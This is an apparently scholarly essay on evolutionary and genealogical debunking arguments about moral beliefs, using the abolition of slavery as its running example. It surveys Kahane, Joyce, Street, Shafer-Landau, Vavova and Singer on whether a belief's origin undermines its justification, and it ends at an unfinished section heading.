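# Evolutionary and Genealogical Debunking of Moral Beliefs That Have Changed Over History

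## What it means to undermine a moral belief by explaining its origin

A debunking argument in ethics is an argument that a moral belief loses its justification because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. The alleged cause might be natural selection, the interests of a ruling class, or a psychological need. Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche both argued this way in the nineteenth century. Philosophers have since written a great deal about evolutionary versions, much of it about moral belief as a whole. The same form of argument applies to individual beliefs, including ones that whole societies adopted or abandoned within a few generations.

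Slavery is the usual example. Societies practised and accepted it for millennia, and the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) repeats the historian Seymour Drescher's phrase for it, "the perennial institution". Almost everyone now condemns it. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* calls abolition philosophers' favourite example of moral progress, meaning a change that improves moral beliefs or practices, though it acknowledges that slavery still exists. If a historian showed that opinion turned against slavery for reasons of trade or party politics, would anyone today have a reason to be less sure that slavery is wrong?

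The historian's discovery raises the question of how sure we are entitled to be that slavery is wrong, even though whether it is wrong does not depend on what made people think so.

### The two premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave the argument a simple general form:

- *Causal premise:* X explains why a person believes that p.
- *Epistemic premise:* X is not a truth-tracking process.
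- *Conclusion:* the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce beliefs because they are true, or at least in correlation with their truth. Eyesight in good light tracks the truth about whether there is a chair in the room. A coin flip does not track the truth about anything, and someone who settled a question that way would have no good reason to keep believing the answer. A process can also fail to track the truth without being random. Kahane also describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and who would have admired the opposite just as much. Her belief is entirely predictable, but her son's conduct makes no difference to it.

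The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane observes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. This doesn't count against relativity, because the rest of the explanation for his belief involves physics. To undermine a belief, an off-track cause has to leave no room for anything that would have tracked the truth, and it has to explain why the person *still* holds the belief. Kahane illustrates the second requirement with a speculation that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might only have led Marx to look for reasons, and good reasons might have sustained the belief from then on. Similarly, a merchant who first turned against the slave trade because a rival was profiting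 from it could later read the testimony of former slaves, and the rivalry would then explain little of the merchant's continued opposition.

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce, and Sinclair quotes it in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In it, one pill makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo and another makes them believe he won. Someone who has always believed that he lost discovers that somebody slipped them the first pill years ago. The discovery puts the belief on what Joyce calls "the dubious list" without showing that it is false, so the sensible response is to look up the battle.

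### Why this is not the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a disreputable origin as a refutation: Marx had a skin disease, therefore workers are not alienated. Kahane's schema avoids it because the conclusion is about the believer's justification. The belief may be true all the same, and someone else may have an excellent argument for it. (People do use "debunk" to mean "expose as false", but Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, traces the word to a rambling speech that a congressman gave in 1820 for the benefit of Buncombe, his constituency. To take the bunk out of something is to deflate it.)

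Often we should examine the reasons for a moral belief directly and ignore its origin. Kahane argues that the origin still matters because in ethics people soon run out of reasons to give. Most people, if pressed on why pain is bad, can only reply that it plainly is. If a belief rests only on an intuition, then explaining that intuition by a process that does not track the truth removes the belief's only support.

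*Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) distinguishes evidence that *rebuts* a belief, by counting against its truth, from evidence that *undermines* it. Epistemologists call the second kind an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. If a thermometer reads 30 degrees, a second thermometer reading 20 rebuts the belief that it is 30 degrees, while learning that the first thermometer is broken undercuts that belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras note that learning our moral beliefs have an explanation that doesn't mention their truth gives us no reason to think slavery is acceptable.

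An invented case shows how far an undercutting defeater can move someone. Ruth wonders whether promises to the dead bind the living. Setting her own feelings aside, she would put her credence, her degree of confidence, at 0.5. But she has a firm conviction that they do bind, and she treats the conviction as evidence, because she thinks she would be three times likelier to have it if it were true: a 60% chance if true, say, and 20% if false. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

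(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Later Ruth learns that her family's claim to its farm rests on a deathbed promise, and that her parents drilled the conviction that such promises bind into their children for the sake of the farm. They would have done so whether or not such promises bind, so she was equally likely to have the conviction in either case. If that probability is 60%, her credence is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which returns it to its starting point rather than reducing it to 0. To get below 0.5, she would need evidence that such promises don't bind, or some reason to think that her upbringing favoured false convictions over true ones. If other considerations had already put her credence at 0.9 before she consulted the conviction, the discovery about the farm would return it to 0.9.

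### Debunking a belief and debunking a change

"Why do people think slavery is wrong?" can be a question about how people living now came to hold that belief, or about how a society that once accepted slavery came to condemn it. Parents, schools and laws largely explain the first, but they don't explain the second, since they once taught people to accept slavery. The philosopher Michael Huemer presses this point against debunkers. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) quotes his objection that purely cultural accounts of morality fail to explain why the culture itself moved in the direction it did.

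Explaining why a society's moral beliefs changed can show that the change wasn't a discovery without undermining the beliefs themselves. Suppose a country gives up slavery because the slaveholders' party loses a war over something else, and the winners' opinions become the respectable ones. If the other side had won, opinion would have gone the other way. Nobody could then cite the shift as a case of people discovering that slavery is wrong. But a citizen who condemns slavery fifty years later, after reading what slaves wrote about it, doesn't hold that belief just because of the war.

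The reverse is possible too. Suppose people turn against slavery because they learn that slaves suffer just as they do, and they already think suffering is bad. There is nothing wrong with that step; it is a response to evidence. Yet if an off-track process gave them the belief that suffering is bad, and they have no other support for it, the conclusion inherits the defect. (Compare an accountant who adds correctly from a made-up opening balance.)

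Discrediting an old moral belief does not establish the one that replaced it. Slaveholders had an obvious interest in thinking slavery permissible, and a debunker can use that interest to cast doubt on their belief. But Kahane points out that the beliefs on both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations, in which case neither side gains much.

All of this depends on getting the history right. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden distinguish evidence that moral reasoning can change minds in general from evidence that it produced a particular historical change, and they hold that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Debunkers face the same problem, because evidence that self-interest often distorts moral opinion does not show that self-interest ended slavery. The philosopher Jinglin Zhou argues that grand narratives of moral history leave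 out the details that determine whether a moral belief is credible, and recommends working case by case.

### One belief or all of them

Sinclair calls a debunking argument local if it is about some moral judgements and global if it is about all of them. Joyce's argument is global. To make it so, Joyce changes the pill example so that the pill implants the *concept* of Napoleon and a disposition to form some kind of belief about him. Joyce thinks that natural selection did something similar with concepts such as obligation and desert, and that every belief that uses them in earnest is therefore suspect. Sharon Street's dilemma for moral realists is comparably broad.

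A global argument requires a strong causal premise. Sinclair notes that an evolutionary account of our *capacity* to make moral judgements does not, by itself, explain any particular judgement. This matters a lot for beliefs that have changed, because people in 1700 and people in 1900 presumably had the same evolved capacity but disagreed about slavery. Bakka (2023), in *Debunking Debunked?*, surveys other difficulties and concludes that current arguments fail to show that no moral belief is justified. Some prove too much, and some may be self-defeating.

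Local arguments have the opposite problem, because they may also undermine beliefs they were not aimed at. Kahane says that anyone who cites an off-track influence on an opponent's belief should first check that the same influence is not behind their own. This is a real danger for evolutionary arguments, because evolution plausibly helped to shape our beliefs about pleasure, pain and death as well as the belief the debunker is targeting. The danger is smaller with a cause like the profits of sugar planters, which might explain many opinions about property and race but hardly the opinion that pain is bad.

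### What there is to track

Whether a process tracks moral truth depends partly on what moral truth is. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral truths hold regardless of what attitudes anyone has or would have on reflection. *Non-naturalist* realists hold that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. *Naturalist* realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about human needs, and can have effects. *Moral antirealism* is the view that no moral truths are independent of attitudes, though some authors also use the term for the view that such truths exist but we cannot know them. *Constructivism* is the view that moral truths are whatever follows from our evaluative attitudes once we have made those attitudes coherent.

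Kahane thinks that debunking arguments presuppose realism. If our deepest attitudes are what make moral claims true, it makes little sense to worry that evolution gave us the wrong ones. Sinclair disagrees, arguing that debunking requires only that moral judgements can be justified, which some antirealists accept. Kahane seems right about our most basic attitudes and Sinclair about most of the rest. A constructivist who flipped a coin to decide what follows from our attitudes would be no more justified in the resulting belief than a realist who did the same.

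### Three tests of tracking

"Truth-tracking" is still a metaphor at this point, and philosophers have tried to replace it with something they can check.

One proposal is *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras add, following Robert Nozick, that we have to hold fixed the method used to form the belief. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Her belief counts as sensitive because she would then have been relying on their word and not on her eyes.

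Debunkers often ask whether we would still think slavery wrong if it weren't. A belief passes this test, and is called sensitive, if we would not hold it were it false. But most philosophers think two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some other respect. If they are right, a basic moral truth, one that says which non-moral features make an act wrong, holds in every possible situation. It is then impossible for acts with those features not to be wrong. On the standard logic of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, including that we would not think those acts wrong. Every belief in a necessary truth therefore passes the test, even the belief that 17 × 23 is 391 when someone forms it by flipping a coin.

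One could still insist on reasoning about the impossible case, but Clarke-Doane replies in *Debunking Arguments* that doing so would undermine far too many beliefs. For example, if atoms in the shape of a chair had somehow not made up a chair, we would still have thought that they did.

The sensitivity test does work for particular verdicts. Sinclair imagines judging that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes agony. Had the act not been wrong, it would not have caused agony, and nobody would have condemned it. This reasoning assumes that the agony makes the act wrong. Sinclair admits that the assumption is unsettling but considers it fair when the burden of proof lies with the debunker. Sinclair also doubts that justification requires sensitivity, because people can be justified in believing something false, and a false belief is never sensitive.

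*Safety* is a different demand. A belief is safe if, using the same method, we could not easily have ended up with a false belief on that question or a similar one. The coin flipper's belief is not safe, since the coin could easily have landed the other way. Necessary truths could not have been different, so the safety of our beliefs about them depends on whether we could easily have believed something else. Clarke-Doane and Baras rely on an odd consequence of this. If evolution was bound to give us certain moral beliefs, as debunkers often say, and those beliefs are true, then they are safe. But this does not help someone who does not yet know whether the beliefs are true, because a belief that everyone was bound to hold can also be false.

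Under the remaining test, the *explanatory* one, a belief is undermined if we can explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. Belief in boulders passes because we need boulders to explain it. Cofnas uses this test, partly because of the trouble with sensitivity. Non-naturalist realists have difficulty meeting it, since they hold that moral facts cause nothing. Naturalist realists have less difficulty. Sinclair points out that we can explain someone's belief about frozen water in terms of H₂O alone without undermining the belief, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if wrongness is some natural fact about suffering, an explanation that includes that fact already includes wrongness. Sinclair also objects that the test is too strict, since everyone is justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise does nothing to explain the belief.

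Clarke-Doane and Baras defend Modal Security, the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. On this principle, only the first two tests matter. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, reply that principles of this sort either miss clear cases of undermining or fail to block debunking arguments. If a version of Joyce's pill had been in all the world's drinking water from the start, everybody would have been bound to believe some basic moral claim. If that claim happened to be true, the belief would be safe and trivially sensitive. Many people will feel that finding out about the water should still make us less confident in the belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss cases with this structure and deny that they refute the principle.

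This dispute matters less for beliefs that changed recently. Three centuries ago a great many people thought slavery acceptable, so it is hard to maintain that human beings were bound to condemn it. Even someone who accepts Modal Security therefore has reason to worry that the belief that slavery is wrong may be unsafe, unless history was bound to go as it did or people now form their views on slavery by a better method.

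## Favouring kin and returning favours: natural selection as the explanation

Some moral beliefs have changed very little across very different times and cultures, including the beliefs that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. Natural selection is most plausible as an explanation of beliefs like these, and the best-known evolutionary debunking argument starts from them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that anyone who takes this explanation seriously should give up realism about morality and about every other judgement of what is good or what we have reason to do.

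### Six judgements and their reversals

Street lists six widely accepted judgements and reverses each one. The last column gives the kind of explanation she proposes for the accepted judgement.

| Accepted | Reversed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| That something would help you survive is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Direct effect on survival |
| That something would benefit a family member is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it | Kin selection |
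| We owe more help to our own children than to complete strangers | We owe more help to complete strangers | Kin selection |
| If someone has treated you well, you have a reason to treat them well | You have a reason to harm them | Reciprocal altruism |
| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment | Reciprocal altruism |
| If someone has harmed you deliberately, you have a reason to shun them or seek their punishment | You have a reason to seek their company and reward them | Reciprocal altruism |

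The reversed judgements are logically possible, but hardly anyone holds them. Street's explanation is that creatures who held them would have left few descendants, because they would have run off cliffs and attacked their own young.

Kin selection is the biologist W. D. Hamilton's account of how helping relatives can spread even when the helper has fewer offspring as a result. Relatives tend to carry the same genes. Roughly, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is the chance that the two share a given gene by common descent. That chance is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper loses one offspring, the gene therefore spreads when a sibling gains more than two, or a cousin more than eight. For a stranger, *r* is close to zero, so no realistic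 benefit is large enough.

Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism explains help between non-relatives. A well-fed hunter loses little by giving away a meal that may save a starving one, so two hunters who take turns sharing both do better, provided that neither keeps feeding someone who never returns the favour. Gratitude for meals and resentment of cheats help to keep such an arrangement going.

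### What selection could have acted on

Natural selection acts only on traits that genes pass on, and Street thinks it implausible that genes explain much of the variation in who accepts a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". Culture and upbringing are better candidates for explaining it. On her account, selection directly shaped *basic evaluative tendencies*, which are unreflective pulls towards experiencing some response as called for. A bird may feel such a pull towards feeding its chicks. Chimpanzees seem to feel one towards helping another chimpanzee that has groomed them, shared food with them or backed them in the group's hierarchy. The capacity for full evaluative judgement, which requires language and the ability to question one's own inclinations, developed late, on top of these tendencies.

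So selection influences our judgements indirectly. People can notice a tendency in themselves and resist it, and Street suggests that selection made us, above all, flexible about what we value. She claims only that if the tendencies had been very different, our judgements would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. Had we evolved more like lions, for example, males would often have felt that they should kill offspring that were not theirs, and the mothers would not have held it against them.

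Street adds in a note that selection explains why a tendency is common in a population, not why an individual has a particular attitude. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the causal premise of a debunking argument is about why a person believes something. Someone who thinks parents owe their children special care may have come to believe it in any of several ways.

### If selection has nothing to do with moral truth

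Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever our attitudes are. If they accept that natural selection shaped our values, the question is whether the selection pressures had any relation to those truths.

If natural selection had no relation to the evaluative truths that realists believe in, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Since the range of possible evaluative judgements is enormous, most of ours would probably be mistaken. Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and so treats it as a reason to reject realism.

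Reasoning about ethics might correct the influence of natural selection on our values. Street grants that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she argues that we reflect on a value by testing it against others that we hold fixed for the moment. If selection skewed all our values, it also skewed the ones we use for testing. This reply fails if reasoning can reach moral truths independently of those values, as some realists believe.

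### If selection tracked moral truth

A realist who says there was a relation must explain it. The obvious proposal is what Street calls the *tracking account*, on which our ancestors did better because they could recognise evaluative truths. Derek Parfit suggested to her that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed.

Street proposes the *adaptive link account* as an alternative to the tracking account. On her view, an evaluative judgement connects a circumstance to a response, much as a reflex connects a hot surface to the withdrawal of a hand, and selection favoured the connections that led to more offspring. On both accounts, it was advantageous to think that one should care for one's children. The tracking account attributes this advantage to our ancestors' grasping a truth, while the adaptive link account attributes it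 to the fact that people who had the thought looked after their children and so left more offspring.

Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly the better scientific explanation. It is simpler, because it does not rely on independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer about how the benefit arose. Noticing a fire helps an animal because fires burn, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and would have to grow and maintain the organs needed to do so. Non-natural moral truths are not physical obstacles or predators, so the realist has to explain how detecting them was useful.

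The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if the tendency directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A defender of tracking can hardly say that we have the tendency because outsiders matter less. This seems to be Street's best point, because most of us think selection led people to mistaken moral judgements here, though it doesn't follow that selection did so in every case.

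Naturalist realists seem better placed to answer the dilemma, since natural facts can affect survival. If wrongness is some fact about human needs, our ancestors might have learned to detect it. Street replies that we would still have to find out which natural facts are the moral ones, and could do so only by relying on evaluative judgements that selection has already shaped. The dilemma then applies to those judgements. It is also unclear how knowing that wrongness is identical with a particular natural fact could have helped anyone to reproduce.

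Another suggestion is that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, as astrophysics is. Street answers that so specialised an ability is unlikely to be a fluke. If instead it grew out of a simpler ability to grasp evaluative truths, that simpler ability needs explaining. (She holds that tracking is the only relation a realist can claim. Defenders of third-factor explanations deny this and look for something that accounts for both the belief and its truth.)

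Pain is probably the hardest case for Street. She asks whether pain is, by definition, a sensation that the sufferer is unreflectively inclined to be rid of. If so, its badness depends partly on the sufferer's attitude. If not, a patient on some new drug might enjoy the same sensation, and it would be odd to insist that the patient still had a reason to stop it. A realist could accept that definition and concede less than Street supposes. Perhaps pain has to involve an attitude, but being in that state is still bad whatever anyone thinks about it on reflection.

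### Street's way out, and its price

Street prefers antirealism, and her main example is a constructivist view. On this view, each of us starts with many evaluative attitudes, whatever their causes. What is true for a person about value is what would survive if that person tested all those attitudes against each other until they fitted together, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The match between what selection favoured and what is valuable is then no coincidence, because selection shaped many of the attitudes on which evaluative truth depends. People can still be wrong. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement would not survive this testing.

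A drawback of this view is that someone with appalling but coherent attitudes would not be mistaken. If the lion-like people's approval of killing infants fitted everything else they valued, they would be right to approve of it, in the only sense of "right" the view allows. The same would be true of a slaveholder whose attitudes still favoured slavery after he had removed every inconsistency from them. We could still oppose such people, but not on the grounds that they had overlooked something.

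Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, adds that the constructivist needs a rule for how attitudes determine truths, and asks why our preference for one rule over another should be free of evolutionary influence. Street answers that we can choose a theory of what value is without judging what is valuable. An alien with entirely different values could follow her argument and reach the same conclusion.

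Debunking explanations also don't usually count against realism. Clarke-Doane imagines that we hear about a new species of bird and then learn that the person who told us is a pathological liar. We would drop our beliefs about the bird, but we wouldn't conclude that facts about birds depend on what we think. So to argue against realism, Street needs the further claim that moral scepticism is too implausible to accept.

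Richard Joyce's conclusion is much closer to scepticism than Street's. Street wants to keep our moral knowledge but change our account of what it is about. Joyce argues that moral judgements lose whatever benefit of the doubt we had given them if moral concepts are innate and the explanation of how we came to have them does not presuppose that any moral belief is true.

Shafer-Landau objects that the pill in Joyce's Napoleon example is the whole cause of the belief, whereas evolution at most inclines us towards certain beliefs, and we can still weigh evidence and correct ourselves. He also argues that if evolution gave us moral concepts, it presumably gave us perceptual and mathematical ones too, and that this origin alone casts no doubt on the beliefs we form with them. The second objection seems more damaging, because explaining why we can make moral judgements does not explain why we make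 any particular one.

### How strong is the biological evidence?

Street says that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right. Her two main pieces of evidence are that common human judgements fit what selection would favour and that our tendencies resemble those of other animals.

These beliefs do fit the evolutionary explanation, but it is easy to overrate the fit as evidence. Shafer-Landau points out that we don't know that people hold them *because* they are adaptive. We infer a prehistoric cause from the beliefs people hold now. Purely cultural transmission could have produced much the same list of six, since a society that taught its members to neglect their children would not last long, whether or not genes were involved.

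Chimpanzees have no sermons or proverbs about returning favours, so the comparison with them supports the view that a tendency to help those who help them and to protect young is inherited. It gives much less support to the view that a judgement as specific as "altruists deserve praise" is inherited. Street herself says that claims about what chimpanzees experience as called for still need careful scientific testing.

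*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* observes that philosophers have given the causal premise far less attention than the epistemic one. Few debunkers work out a detailed evolutionary history, and fewer still assess whether it is plausible. It is reasonable to conclude that selection very probably contributed to partiality towards kin and to reciprocity, but that nobody has measured how much of anyone's considered moral outlook it explains. Street's argument requires a large contribution, because her sceptical conclusion depends on the claim that selection has thoroughly contaminated our values.

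### Can we say that we are probably wrong?

Even if the contribution is large, the epistemic premise still has to hold, and Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that debunkers have trouble even stating it. They might rely on the principle that we should give up a belief if we have no good reason, independent of the beliefs in question, to think it true. But our perceptual beliefs fail that test too. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we can't show that our senses are reliable, and we also lose the theory of evolution. The principle therefore leads to scepticism about everything, and evolution plays no part in the argument.

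So debunkers need a weaker principle, that we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it *mistaken*. To apply it, they must show that the beliefs selection favours differ from the true ones. Vavova gives the example of race. It may once have been adaptive to distrust people who look different, and we believe that racial discrimination is wrong, so the adaptive belief here differs from the true one. But this example relies on a moral belief. If debunkers may rely on that belief, realists may rely on the belief that pain is bad and survival good, and can then argue that many of the beliefs selection favoured are true. If neither side may rely on any moral beliefs, morality could be about anything, and we cannot tell whether selection led us towards the moral truth or away from it.

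Debunkers can reply that we sometimes recognise a bad method without knowing any of the answers. Shafer-Landau, who is not a debunker, gives the example of someone who announces the exact number of fish in the sea. If we discover that he took the figure from the US trade deficit, we can dismiss it without counting any fish. But we do know something about the subject here, since we know there is no reason for the number of fish to match the trade deficit.

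A roulette wheel that picks at random from 38 answers, exactly one of which is right, has a 1 in 38 chance of picking the right one, whichever answer that is. Some debunkers think evolution is relevantly like the wheel, but on Street's account selection is not random with respect to content, because it favours survival, offspring and reciprocity over their opposites. A process that always gives the same answer to a question is either always right or always wrong about it, and we need to know something about the truth to tell which. Vavova's objection is therefore stronger against debunkers who think our moral tendencies were inevitable than against those who think these tendencies were an accident.

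The debunker might instead say that, once we set our moral beliefs aside, we should spread our confidence evenly over all possible moralities, so the morality that natural selection gave us is very probably wrong. Shafer-Landau answers that our perceptual beliefs are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and nobody distrusts eyesight for that reason.

Vavova concludes that a debunking argument is potentially stronger the less it tries to debunk. Her example of one that works draws on hiring studies, which found that people rate the same CV more highly under a stereotypically white name than under a stereotypically black one. Anyone who thinks names are irrelevant to merit has a reason to distrust such ratings, including their own. The argument works because it leaves our other beliefs about merit in place, and an evolutionary explanation of the bias would add little to it.

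### Inevitable or accidental?

Whether selection could easily have gone another way also matters for safety, the requirement that we could not easily have ended up with a false belief. Clarke-Doane puts the point about beliefs we were bound to hold in terms of probability. Take a basic moral truth p, and suppose that such truths are necessary, so that the objective probability of p is 1. If evolution was bound to make us believe p, the probability that we believe it is also close to 1. But then

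Pr(p is true and we believe p) ≈ 1,

and the more irresistible the evolutionary pressure, the safer the belief. The calculation assumes that p is true, but Clarke-Doane's point is that the evolutionary story gives us no *new* reason to doubt that our belief is safe. On his principle of Modal Security, it therefore cannot undermine the belief.

The philosopher Michael Ruse instead stresses that our moral convictions are an accident of how we evolved, and Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, shows that this difference matters a great deal. Ruse's example is termites, which have to eat one another's faeces to replace parasites that they need for digestion. If our ancestors had lived that way, our highest duties would have been very strange. Darwin had already speculated that people reared like hive-bees would think it a sacred duty for unmarried females to kill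 their brothers. If we could easily have evolved such convictions, and they would have been false, our actual convictions look unsafe.

The biologist Jeffrey Schloss, however, argues that a capacity for moral judgement can evolve only under tight constraints, including high intelligence, dependent infants, long parental care and lasting pair bonds. A moral termite may be as impossible as a square circle. Hopster thinks that the debunker can use either loose or tight constraints. Loose ones support Ruse's worry about accident, and tight ones confirm that evolution strongly influenced our morality, which is what Street needs. But that holds only if Modal Security is false. Someone who accepts the principle will say that tight constraints make our beliefs safe, so Street's premise doesn't undermine them even if it is true.

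### Fires, tigers and arithmetic

Selection also shaped our eyes and our habits of inference, so a debunker has to explain why the argument doesn't undermine our trust in perception and reasoning. Street answers that the tracking account is the better explanation of beliefs about fires and predators, because any explanation of why it helped to believe that a predator was coming has to mention predators.

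Shafer-Landau replies that we know this only because we already trust some of our perceptions, and that we should be allowed to trust some of our moral beliefs in the same way. The two cases are not quite parallel. The biology we learn by trusting our senses refers to predators when it explains our beliefs about predators. Even if we also trust our moral beliefs, biology still explains them without referring to moral truths.

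Beliefs about evidence are harder for the debunker to handle. We think that if every tiger so far has eaten meat, that is a reason to expect the next one to eat meat. Street has argued elsewhere that selection gave us this habit of treating some facts as reasons because it was useful, and that realism about reasons for belief faces the same dilemma. Vavova objects that a debunker who also rejects our beliefs about evidence can't argue for anything, since the debunking argument itself is supposed to give us a reason to believe its conclusion.

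Joyce says that an argument would be absurd if it discredited "1 + 1 = 2" along with morality. He claims that his own argument doesn't do this, because we cannot see how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped anyone unless it was true. Clarke-Doane disagrees. If someone is behind a bush with one lion to the left and another to the right, what matters to that person's survival is that there are two lions. We can state this in pure logic, using "a lion", "another lion" and "no others", without mentioning numbers. The belief about numbers would therefore have been just as useful if numbers did not exist.

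But this explains only why the belief helps with lions. To explain why it also helps with cliffs, berries and everything else, we seem to need a more powerful logic, and knowledge of that logic may be as puzzling as knowledge of arithmetic. Clarke-Doane acknowledges the problem and sketches other ways round it. If one of them works, anyone who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds is under pressure to reject mathematical realism too, as Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics*. Joyce could not accept this conclusion by his own standard, though an antirealist about both could.

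### Beliefs that selection does not obviously explain

Shafer-Landau's main reply to debunkers is that selection hasn't produced all our moral beliefs. Concern for distant peoples and future generations, kindness to small animals and impartial benevolence do not look adaptive. If some of these beliefs are credible and don't come from selection, we can use them to check the ones that do.

Debunkers may answer that these beliefs grew out of sympathy and reciprocity, which selection did favour. Perhaps they did, but Shafer-Landau insists that debunkers must show this for each belief. Otherwise they are counting adaptive beliefs as evidence for their theory without counting non-adaptive ones as evidence against it.

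He concedes that this does not help someone who is already unsure whether our moral faculties are reliable. Someone who has just been spun round cannot find west by relying on their dizzy sense of direction. A landmark would help, but ethics seems to have no equivalent, because the doubt extends to every moral belief our faculties produce. He tentatively suggests that one way out would be to show that we form some moral beliefs by a kind of reasoning we already trust in other subjects.

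Hopster accepts that natural selection may fail to explain some, perhaps many, of our moral beliefs. The judgement that all human beings deserve respect, whatever group they belong to, became widely accepted only recently, and a tendency that evolved long ago cannot explain the timing.

But a realist who says that people came to accept the judgement because they grasped a moral truth is making a causal claim about history, and Hopster argues that debunkers should contest that claim. They would have to show that the best historical explanation of the change doesn't appeal to moral truths that hold independently of our attitudes. Hopster sketches such an explanation, in which people extended an evolved capacity for empathy under the influence of new factual knowledge, attitudes learned from their society, and a norm of impartiality that may itself have evolutionary roots. He doesn't test it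 against any particular change, which he says would take detailed case studies.

The contest would also leave out non-naturalist realists who hold that moral truths cause nothing. They do not expect moral truths to appear in a historical explanation, and have to account for our knowledge of them in some other way. Hopster suggests that the slowness of the change is a problem for the realists who do take part, because they have to explain why people took so long if they were tracking the truth that everyone deserves equal respect. Huemer answers that moral facts can be hard to discover. We would expect slow progress from both a difficult discovery and gradual social change, so the pace alone does not favour either side.

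## Concern for strangers and animals: undermining old beliefs to support new ones

Many people now believe that all human beings have the same basic moral standing and that some animals matter for their own sake. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that natural selection does not straightforwardly explain either belief. Prehistoric groups depended on animals, so a group that gave animals moral weight would have lost meat, hides and labour. A group that treated outsiders as equals would have passed up chances to exploit weaker neighbours and been vulnerable to neighbours without such scruples.

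Shafer-Landau used beliefs like these to defend morality as a whole against evolutionary debunking, but other philosophers use them to attack part of it. If natural selection explains why we favour our own group but not why we care about everyone, perhaps we should distrust the favouritism and keep the wider concern. In this strategy, called *selective debunking*, philosophers use the origin of one moral belief to discredit it and so strengthen a rival belief whose origin looks better, which works only if the two origins actually differ.

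### Egoism, partiality and universal benevolence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that two conflicting principles were self-evident on reflection. According to rational egoism, each person should promote only their own good. According to universal benevolence, one individual's good matters no more than another's from an impartial standpoint. Sidgwick ended *The Methods of Ethics* without finding a rational way to choose between them, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason.

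Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that evolutionary theory gives us reason to favour universal benevolence over egoism. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves and their kin, so we would find egoism and partiality attractive whether or not they were correct. It does not explain belief in universal benevolence, they say, which we can credit to a general capacity for reasoning. One of their conditions for trusting an intuition, which they think universal benevolence meets but egoism does not, is that no plausible account traces it to evolution or to another process that doesn't track the truth. If they are right, realists can answer Street by pointing to at least one moral belief that selection did not contaminate. Crisp (2025), in a paper of the same title, adds that egoism is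 vulnerable because of its assumptions about personal identity.

Singer's interest in this goes beyond Sidgwick's puzzle. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good, counting everyone's good equally, conflicts with many common intuitions. Its defenders have often explained those intuitions away as relics of discredited religious doctrines, but Singer looks for the explanation in prehistory.

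Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts that the argument targets the right belief. Selection plausibly explains why people think they have a reason to look after themselves, but universal benevolence also implies that they have such a reason, since one's own good counts along with everyone else's. Universal benevolence conflicts with the belief that one's own good, or one's family's, has *priority*, and selection may well explain that belief. Rational egoism is the much stronger view that one has no reason to promote anyone else's good except as a means to one's own. Evolutionary theorists have long argued that thoroughgoing egoists would have done badly in small, close-knit communities, so selection may instead explain why most people reject egoism.

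Kahane is also suspicious of confident claims that evolution *can't* explain something, which he calls "just not so stories". A scenario Buchanan and Powell discuss gives some grounds for this suspicion. Suppose the earliest humans lived in tiny families and rarely met anyone else. A disposition to help everyone they met would have been a good way of helping kin. Culture would have had to restrict this kindness to insiders only later, when groups grew and began to compete. Evolution would then explain the indiscriminate concern, and culture would explain the favouritism. Buchanan and Powell think the evidence instead points to early humans who lived in tight, competing groups. But the asymmetry Singer relies on depends on which of these histories is correct.

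### The problem of pain

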